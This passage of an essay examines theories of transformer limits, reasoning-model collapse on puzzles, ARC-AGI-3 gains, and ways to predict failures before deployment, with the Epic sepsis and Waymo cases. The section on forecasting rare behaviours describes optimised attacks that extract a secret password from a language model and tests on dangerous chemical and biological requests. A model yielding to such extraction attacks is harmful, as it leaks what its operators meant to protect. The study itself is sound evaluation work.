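Theories of what transformers can do often conflict. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven of them on 19 tasks. They worked out which tasks are easy or hard under each theory, adding proofs where none existed, and then trained small transformers to test these predictions.

To test longer inputs, they trained each model on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested it on sizes up to 256, where size is, for example, the number of bits in a string or nodes in a graph. They combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings and trained each of the 27 combinations five times. They counted a task as easy if at least one of these 135 models scored 90% or more at every input size, on a scale where the best constant answer scores zero for most tasks. They had to simplify three lookup tasks for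 this test, which left 16 outcomes to compare with the theories.

| Theory | How it describes a transformer | Outcomes matched |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier symbols | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free languages | Each attention head picks out a single earlier token | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, with gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 8 of 16 |
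| Massively parallel computation | Machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 8 of 16 |
| Bounded attention prefix oracles | A limited amount of information passes from earlier to later tokens | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 5 of 6 |

Ten of the 16 tasks were hard, so predicting "hard" every time would have been correct for 10. Of the theories that cover all 16, only C-RASP did better. Its lead of three tasks is modest evidence because several tasks are variants of one another.

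The standard for success was also lenient. On strings of one kind of bracket nested to any depth, one model out of 135 succeeded, but C-RASP's forecast of "easy" still counts as correct. A developer who trained a single model would almost certainly have seen it fail.

### Why forecasts of failure did better

Across all seven theories, 27 of 34 forecasts of "hard" were right (79%), compared with 33 of 68 forecasts of "easy" (49%). Part of this gap arises because most of the tasks were hard, so random guesses of "hard" would have been right about 61% of the time and random guesses of "easy" about 39%. Both kinds of forecast did better than chance, and forecasts of "hard" did so by a wider margin.

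Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to how theorists arrive at each kind of forecast. Theorists often count a task as easy because someone has constructed suitable weights by hand, but training may never find those weights. Other theories set only an upper limit on what a transformer can do. TC⁰ circuits can do everything that a standard transformer can, so a task they cannot do is also impossible for the transformer, but it may still fail at tasks they can do. Two of the theories limit communication between tokens but allow unlimited computation at each token, which makes many tasks look easier than they are.

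A forecast of failure can be correct for the wrong reason. The largest training set for parity on eight-bit strings had 65,536 examples, although only 256 such strings exist. The models were still right on only 50% to 59% of the training examples they were checked on. With so few answers to memorise, the obstacle was probably the training process rather than what a transformer can represent. The sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining this. Changing any one bit changes the parity, and the theory shows that weights that compute such a function stop working after small changes, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find.

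The result was similar when models had to determine whether a given edge appears in a list of edges. Models trained only on the final answer failed, as C-RASP predicted. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every edge as a match or not. With this training, one combination of model size and positional encoding succeeded on graphs of up to 256 nodes.

C-RASP's forecasts look less accurate on tasks that the models could learn. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested models at the same size. At size 256, the models could learn seven of the 16 tasks. C-RASP's forecasts for longer inputs were right on four of those seven, while a forecast of "easy" for all seven would have been right on five. All eight of C-RASP's correct forecasts of failure on longer inputs were for tasks that the models also failed to learn when trained at size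 256. In these experiments, C-RASP was therefore better at identifying tasks that transformers cannot learn at all than tasks where they learn a rule that fails on longer inputs.

### C-RASP and lookup by content

Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were for tasks with brackets nested at most four deep. One task used one kind of bracket and the other used two. A C-RASP program exists for both, but no trained model was reliable up to size 256. The models had to list the legal next symbols at every position, so a single mistake in a string of 512 brackets counted as failure.

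The third miss was the opposite error, because the theory predicted failure and some models succeeded. The task is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and report the symbol that came after it. In the string `c a b d a`, the earlier "a" comes before "b", so the answer is "b". Many researchers think language models rely on this operation when they continue a pattern in a text. C-RASP has no program for it, because counts can't select a position by its content. Attention in real models can do this, and 5 of the 27 combinations succeeded at every length up to 256.

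Altabaa and colleagues also prove that this gap is large for a task in which a model must look up one of $2^m$ stored keys and return its value. One attention head can do this with vectors of $m+2$ numbers, whereas a C-RASP program needs a number of counting operations that grows at least in proportion to $2^m/m$. For about a million keys ($m = 20$), the vectors have 22 numbers, and $2^m/m$ is about 52,000.

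Chains of lookups were much harder to learn. Even when trained and tested at the same length, the models managed two lookups in a row only on strings of eight symbols, and never managed three. These chains had counted as easy under every theory except C-RASP and sensitivity, and sensitivity does not cover the task.

No theory predicted which positional encoding would work. Models needed relative encodings for one-step lookup, but handled brackets of any depth only without positional encoding. Huang and colleagues' theorem relates some encodings to different versions of C-RASP, but it describes an idealised learner.

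### Language models with and without written reasoning

The same tasks also test the third view, because large language models have far more parameters and training data than these small transformers. Altabaa and colleagues gave 17 of the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three solved examples in each prompt. They first switched off reasoning, so the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The table shows some of the results. It counts a task as a success for language models if at least one of the five was reliable at size 128.

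| Task | C-RASP forecast | Small transformers, longer inputs | Language models, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | Easy | Success | Success |
| Majority | Easy | Success | Failure |
| Parity | Hard | Failure | Failure |
| One lookup by content | Hard | Success | Failure |
| Two lookups in a row | Hard | Failure | Failure |
| One kind of bracket, any depth | Easy | Success | Failure |
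| Is this edge in the graph? | Hard | Failure | Success |
| Is there a path between two nodes? | Hard | Failure | Failure |

The language models succeeded on only 2 of the 17 tasks. Predictions based on C-RASP matched 12 of the 17 outcomes, while predicting failure on every task would have matched 15. Scale alone was not enough either, since the language models failed at majority and one-step lookup, which much smaller models had learned from thousands of examples of the exact task. A supporter of the third view can therefore attribute the failures to a lack of practice, but would then have to accept that broad training on text doesn't provide it.

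With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity and finding paths. The main exceptions were brackets and binary addition. The bracket task was probably hard mainly because the answer had to be a long list of legal next symbols. On addition, GPT-5 sometimes ran out of tokens, but excluding those answers would not have turned any failure into a success.

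All seven theories describe a single pass through the network. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, so these theories no longer rule out any of the tasks. The remaining limits are how reliably the model carries out each step and how much text it can keep track of.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search that tries digits and backtracks after a contradiction. The models failed once the text grew past a certain length, but models of the same size that regularly replaced their text with a short summary reliably solved very hard Sudokus. The paper's theory predicted that larger models would handle longer text, while an earlier theory implied that more precise arithmetic would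 help. Larger models did handle longer text, as predicted, and going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results come from only one type of puzzle.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers set off a public argument about reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules.

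In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a line, in at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

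On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, and beyond some threshold the accuracy of both fell to zero. Collapse began at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, which take 127 or 255 moves, but in River Crossing most models failed with three pairs, a puzzle of only 11 moves. Near the threshold, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

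The number of moves doesn't determine difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost perfect accuracy on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues offer the third view's explanation, suggesting that the training data contained few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

Lawsen (2025) criticized the study within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing with six or more pairs is impossible in a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. Lawsen also argued that output limits could explain the failures in Tower of Hanoi. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the models were limited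 to 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. But that can't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early on, for example around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

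*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers requested only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position, so the length of the answer could not explain a failure. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

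On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the earlier models had failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. A small change that left fewer solutions therefore caused failures even though a large increase in size had not.

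The success with programs suggests that models can produce the correct rule and still fail to apply it hundreds of times without a program. Shojaee and colleagues left programs out to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. A user who needs only the list of moves can avoid this failure by letting the model run a program.

### How small errors add up to a collapse

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly on longer problems even if its method still works. If each move is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a solution of $L$ moves is correct with probability $p^L$. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles $L$, which roughly squares the probability of a correct solution.

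| Disks | Moves | $p$ = 99% | $p$ = 99.9% | $p$ = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Making errors ten times rarer moves the collapse by only three or four disks, so a much improved model can still seem to fail in the same way on a slightly larger puzzle.

A constant error rate per move does not explain all of Shojaee and colleagues' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but within 50 moves with 12. If the rate were constant, the first error would come at the same point on average in both puzzles, so something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

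Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) looked for collapse in newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and had a program check every solution. The models were accurate on easy versions, but past a certain difficulty their accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later in 2026, so these results do not show where the thresholds are now.

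Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy would fall gradually if models followed a real algorithm and abruptly if they matched patterns. The table above shows that this test is unreliable, because a model that followed the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate would also lose accuracy abruptly as disks were added. Their paper uses the same formula. They also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which every declining curve has. Their finding that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence of narrow learning.

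### Training on easier problems first

If models fail because they have not learned how to combine steps, teaching them simple problems before complex ones might help. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* with six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. They used made-up arithmetic stories and logic puzzles so that they could set the difficulty by the number of steps or characters. In one set of stories, they trained the models on problems of one to five steps and tested them on problems of up to 18 steps.

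Training on problems in order of difficulty gave no consistent benefit over training on the same range of problems in random order. The table shows accuracy on these stories after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers.

| Model and training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained on the task | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, random order | 90% | 60% | 27% |
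| Llama 3.2 1B, easy to hard | 91% | 63% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained on the task | 75% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random order | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, easy to hard | 97% | 94% | 87% |

Training on short problems greatly improved accuracy on longer ones, which is evidence that such models learn something general. The kind of training mattered more than the order. Imitating worked solutions sometimes made models less accurate on harder problems than before training, while reinforcement learning generally made them more accurate.

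The formula for accumulating errors can help show whether accuracy falls only because longer problems have more steps, or also because the steps become less reliable. If the error rate per step is constant, a model that solves 90% of five-step problems should solve $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of ten-step problems. The smaller Llama model solved only 60%, so its steps became less reliable on longer problems. The formula predicts 96% for the larger model, which solved 94%, so accumulated errors explain most of its decline. This suggests that the larger model had learned a rule that works better on longer problems, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

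### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Training data probably contain many solutions to Tower of Hanoi, which is an old puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation built another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, from interactive environments that were new to every model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the aim is to create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The player has to explore each environment, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%.

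By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

A forecast in March that language models would keep scoring near zero on such tasks would have been badly wrong within eight months. Theories of what a transformer can compute in one pass would not have improved the forecast, because these models reason in many steps and act on what they observe. The rise therefore supports the third view, in which failures disappear as models and training improve, but it doesn't show what kind of training caused it.

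The models may have become better at exploring unfamiliar settings in general. They may also have practised on many similar games, which would make the kind of task familiar even though the environments were new. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had seen in earlier versions that even carefully built tests could become easier to overfit as developers added training data to target them. They hoped interactive environments would test adaptation more directly, but a developer can still generate thousands of new games of the same general type, and outsiders don't know how much the companies did this.

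On the third view, practice on similar games is just broad training, like the drawings that helped CLIP. The distinction hardly matters for using the model on another game, but it matters a lot for a different kind of task, such as running unfamiliar laboratory equipment, because 79% on games might not predict much about how well the model would do there.

The same model, Astra, scored 30 points higher and solved the whole benchmark when the setup changed. Some failures on harder problems may therefore also come from how a model receives information and keeps track of its earlier actions. A user might be able to remove these failures without further training.

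### What would settle the question

A fair test of theories of length generalisation would include only tasks that models have already learned at the training lengths. Before anyone trained the models, theorists would publish forecasts classing each task as easy or hard to extend to longer inputs. Researchers would then train larger models on more varied short examples, without adding longer ones. If accuracy on long inputs rose for the easy tasks but stayed low for the hard ones, the forecasts would have held despite the increase in scale. If it rose for both, the theories would apply only to small models.

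Tests of reasoning models need to vary a problem's length separately from its familiarity. Researchers could invent puzzles with Tower of Hanoi's structure but different surface rules, and check that every case has a solution that fits within the output limit. If models failed at the same length on invented and familiar puzzles, the cause would be difficulty carrying out steps. If they failed much earlier on the invented ones, lack of practice would be the better explanation. Researchers could also measure the error rate per move on short cases and use it to forecast accuracy on long ones. *LEAD* (2026) uses an answer format for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping that separates choosing the wrong move from recording its result incorrectly.

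Testing whether models' skill on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to unfamiliar tasks would require a new kind of task, designed in secret and used once on models that developers had finished training before it became public. People would attempt it too, to check that it was possible. If models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 came close to human scores on the first attempt, their skill would have carried over. If they started near 1% again and caught up only after some months of further training, practice on that kind of task would be the more likely cause of their gains. Developers could also test this more directly by removing all ARC-like games from one model's training data and comparing its score with that of an otherwise identical model.

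## What can be learned before deployment data exist

A developer deciding whether to release a model has the model itself, its training data and some idea of how people will use it. The four views differ on how well the developer can predict failures from this information. The developer can run four kinds of test at this stage, each of which depends on a different assumption.

### Holding out the largest examples

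The most direct test is to simulate the shift. The developer sorts the labelled examples by size or complexity, trains a model on the smaller or simpler ones, and measures its error on the rest. Repeating this at several sizes gives a curve of error against size, which the developer can extend to the sizes expected in deployment.

Yehudai and colleagues varied the size gap between training and test graphs in their seven collections. Besides training on the smallest 50% of graphs and testing on the largest 10%, they tried a wider gap (training on the smallest 30%, testing on the largest 5%) and a narrower one (training on the smallest 50%, testing on graphs between the 60th and 70th percentiles). Ordinary models did worse as the gap widened, so a hold-out test with a narrow gap underestimates how much error to expect across a wide one.

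Extending the curve of error against graph size works only if error keeps changing in the same way beyond the tested sizes. Suppose a graph neural network has learned the correct update rule for finding the distance from a marked node to every other node on a ring. If it runs the rule for ten rounds, it is right about nodes up to ten steps away and wrong about the rest. Tests on rings of up to 21 nodes would therefore show no error, even though error rises on larger rings.

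| Nodes in the ring | Steps to the farthest node | Use | Nodes with a wrong distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | Training | 0% |
| 16 | 8 | Held out | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | Held out | 0% |
| 24 | 12 | Deployment | 13% |
| 40 | 20 | Deployment | 48% |
| 100 | 50 | Deployment | 79% |

The error is zero at every tested size, so extending the curve predicts no errors at 100 nodes. Someone who knew about the ten rounds could have worked out the threshold without testing, as the second view recommends. For a large language model, nobody knows the rule well enough to do this.

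Sorting graphs by size can also change the class proportions. In several of Yehudai and colleagues' collections, the class that is most common among large graphs is a minority among small ones.

| Collection | Average nodes, small and large graphs | That class's share of small graphs | Its share of large graphs | Model's accuracy on large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (molecules) | 20 and 61 | 37.7% | 80.8% | 65.9% |
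| D&D (proteins) | 144 and 746 | 35.5% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Proteins | 15 and 138 | 42.0% | 90.2% | 76.0% |

D&D and Proteins were the two collections on which accuracy did not fall. But on all three collections, always predicting a single class would have beaten the model on large graphs. Steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a correct rule, unless the developer also compares the model with one that always gives the same answer.

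### Distance from the training data

A second test uses a description of the expected inputs and needs no labels. A chemist knows which molecules the simulations will cover, and a network engineer has the planned layout. They can calculate how much these inputs differ from the training data in local structure or connectivity, for instance with the $d$-patterns and the spectral distance described earlier. The result is a useful warning if errors come from unfamiliar structure and the chosen distance measures the relevant structure.

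Yehudai and colleagues trained a graph neural network to count edges in random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, then tested it on graphs of 100 nodes. The loss was about 1.8 million when each node in the larger graphs had about twice as many neighbours as in training, but 5.1 when the number of neighbours matched training.

Results on real graphs were less consistent, as the fall in accuracy on NCI1 showed. The change in class proportions may explain part of that fall. Yehudai and colleagues' comparison of small and large graphs also used only the 20 most common patterns in each group, so it could have missed rare patterns that matter. A short distance therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold, and it can't rule out a concept shift.

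### Signs inside the model

Two networks with the same test score may represent their inputs differently, and some researchers use these differences to try to predict failures. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* (2025) reported that image classifiers tend to do worse on new classes when they compress each familiar class into fewer dimensions. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues developed this into a test that uses only familiar images.

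An image classifier turns each picture into a vector just before its final layer. The vectors of all dog pictures form a cloud, and so do those of all cat pictures. A simple measure of a cloud's dimension is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th independent direction. Four equal variances give a dimension of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give about 1.2. Chou and colleagues mainly use a related measure, the effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter most for telling classes apart. A second measure, utility, is low when a network has squeezed its classes together more than separating them requires.

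A low dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues suggest that a network with very compressed classes has overspecialised and relies on few features. For example, a network that keeps only what distinguishes cats from dogs may have lost the details needed to recognise a castle.

To test this, they trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the random seed. All the networks scored between 88% and 95% on familiar test images. They then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier to sort its vectors into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and measured that classifier's accuracy. The table gives the correlations, from a poster by Chou and colleagues, between this accuracy and two measurements on familiar images.

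| Design | Correlation with ID accuracy | Correlation with effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Chou and colleagues also tested their two geometric measures on published ImageNet models. For each of 20 model designs, a public library offers older and newer weights, and the newer ones always score higher on ImageNet. They compared how well the two versions transferred to nine other datasets. When both measures predicted that the same version would transfer better, it did so in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

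This result is a clear failure for ID accuracy, but it supports the geometric measures less than it seems to. Those measures favoured the older weights for nearly every design, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. On the two largest vision transformers, the choice based on geometry was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

The test also covers only one kind of OOD data, new classes, for which someone trains a new final layer with new labels. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes but damaged the images, ID accuracy was the best predictor. The measures rank models but don't give an error rate, and the ranking holds only among models with similar ID accuracy, because untrained networks also have a very high dimension. For language models, the geometric measures discussed earlier added almost no predictive power beyond ID loss.

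### A few labelled examples from the target

Before releasing a model, a developer can often get a few examples of the data it is meant to handle, such as by running a quantum-chemical calculation on one large molecule. Yehudai and colleagues added labelled 100-node graphs to a training set of graphs with 40 to 50 nodes.

| Labelled large graphs | Loss, counting edges | Loss, counting each node's neighbours |
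|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 million | 363 |
| 1 | 679 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 43 | 0.018 |

A single graph removed more than 99.9% of the loss on both tasks. Results varied widely between runs, but the gain was far larger than that variation. It also fits the earlier edge-counting example, in which denser graphs ruled out the wrong rules. On the seven real collections, accuracy also rose with each addition of labelled large graphs, but by much less. Relying on a few examples assumes that they resemble the rest of the deployment data.

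Ten labelled examples can be enough to repair a model, but measuring its accuracy takes hundreds that the developer hasn't used for training. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from only ten such examples has a standard error of about 14 points.

### What a clean test record proves

The rarer a failure is, the more tests it takes to rule it out. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is 4.9%, so 300 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure is about $3/n$ at the same confidence, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million such tests.

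This limit holds only for the distribution the tests came from. Suppose that a self-driving car fails only when it meets a closed road, which happens on one trip in 1,000. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 random trips without a failure. The limit of 1% is still correct, because the true failure rate is 0.1%. But if the car moves to a city where one trip in 20 meets a closure, it will fail on 5% of trips.

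### Forecasting the worst case from milder ones

Developers can learn more from tests that produced no failures by measuring how close each test came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability $p$ that a given prompt produces a harmful answer, even if the sampled answer was harmless, and converts it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the ten highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives an estimate of how rare prompts with even higher scores are.

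In an invented example, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 1 to the score.

| Share of prompts above the score | Score | Probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1 | 6.6% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 37% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 69% | Forecast |

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result in 86% of cases. The researchers assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

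Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain when such forecasts come out too low. The quantity forecast is the worst risk score, not the failure rate, and they split the error into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual worst score} \approx T + C - G$$

$T$ comes from fitting a line to only a few top scores, and with ten scores it usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. $C$ depends on the shape of the tail and is negative if very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, which can outweigh $T$. $G$ appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, even though the rare ones produce the worst case.

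Their main experiment creates this last situation. A language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of prompts are attacks optimised to extract it. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, whereas 891 deployment prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. A forecast based on the test set will therefore usually be too low.

Forecasts can also fail on natural data. Schwarzer and Niekum evaluated eleven language models on prompts from real users that a public dataset marks as toxic, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven. But with a larger test set of 5,000 prompts or conversations, forecasts for four of five other measures, including reply length, were too high on average.

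Schwarzer and Niekum also fine-tune models to make their worst cases easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. An early version without a safeguard improved the forecast but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The training needs examples of the rare attacks, and they tested it only on kinds of input covered in training.

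Distribution shift adds further error. The squared error of the original forecast more than quadrupled when test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts came from the other families. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. This supports the fourth view, that nothing is guaranteed without assumptions about the shift.

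### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The health-records company Epic built a sepsis warning into its hospital software, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to develop the model. The model was a simpler statistical one than a deep network, but the problem of transfer is the same. Hundreds of American hospitals had the warning before independent researchers published a large test of it.

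*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

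A hospital could have found this out before switching on the alerts by running the model on its own past records. This is the fourth test, and the labels already existed. With 100 past sepsis cases, the estimated share of missed cases would have had a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

In 2022, Epic changed the model's input variables and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data first, according to Ross (2022) in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original model's predictions were about as good as chance when they counted only those made before doctors began to suspect sepsis. The model had apparently picked up signs of the doctors' own suspicions, which may have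 been part of the trouble. A test on old records can hide this kind of spurious correlation if it includes predictions made after doctors suspect sepsis.

### Waymo and closed freeways

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

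In the month this analysis ends, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix their software. Cars in the fleet had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had passed ramp closure signs, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports.

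The problem recurred, and on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, citing repeated entries into work zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It later issued another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

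These two records are compatible because closures account for few of the 270 million miles and so hardly affect the average. Waymo also says that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of injury crashes would not include them, and a regulator who looked only at that count would have had no warning.

It is unclear whether the training data contained too few freeway closures or the cars failed for some other reason. In either case, a random sample of ordinary trips was a poor way to look for the problem. Testing the cars at many different closures and counting those failures separately would have been more informative, but someone first has to think of closures as a separate kind of input, which is difficult to do in advance for every rare situation.

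### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and it covers far more cases than testing does. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, so a failure that affects one ride in 100,000 would happen about five times a week but would almost certainly not occur in 300 test rides.

Many mistakes go unreported, however, and one way to estimate them is to track how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data and correct for its known mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of shifted inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, and this week it flagged 22% of all inputs. The true share of shifted inputs is then

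$$\frac{0.22 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.20$$

If 20% of current inputs are shifted, and the model is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest, its current accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$. Estimates made this way were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points on five image datasets with simulated deployments. But the 60% has to come from earlier tests on shifted data, so the estimate may be badly wrong for a new kind of shift.

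Checking a sample of real outcomes avoids that assumption, but acting on the model's predictions can change those outcomes. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct alert then looks like a false alarm. Hospitals can avoid this by first running the model on current patients and recording its scores without showing them to staff.
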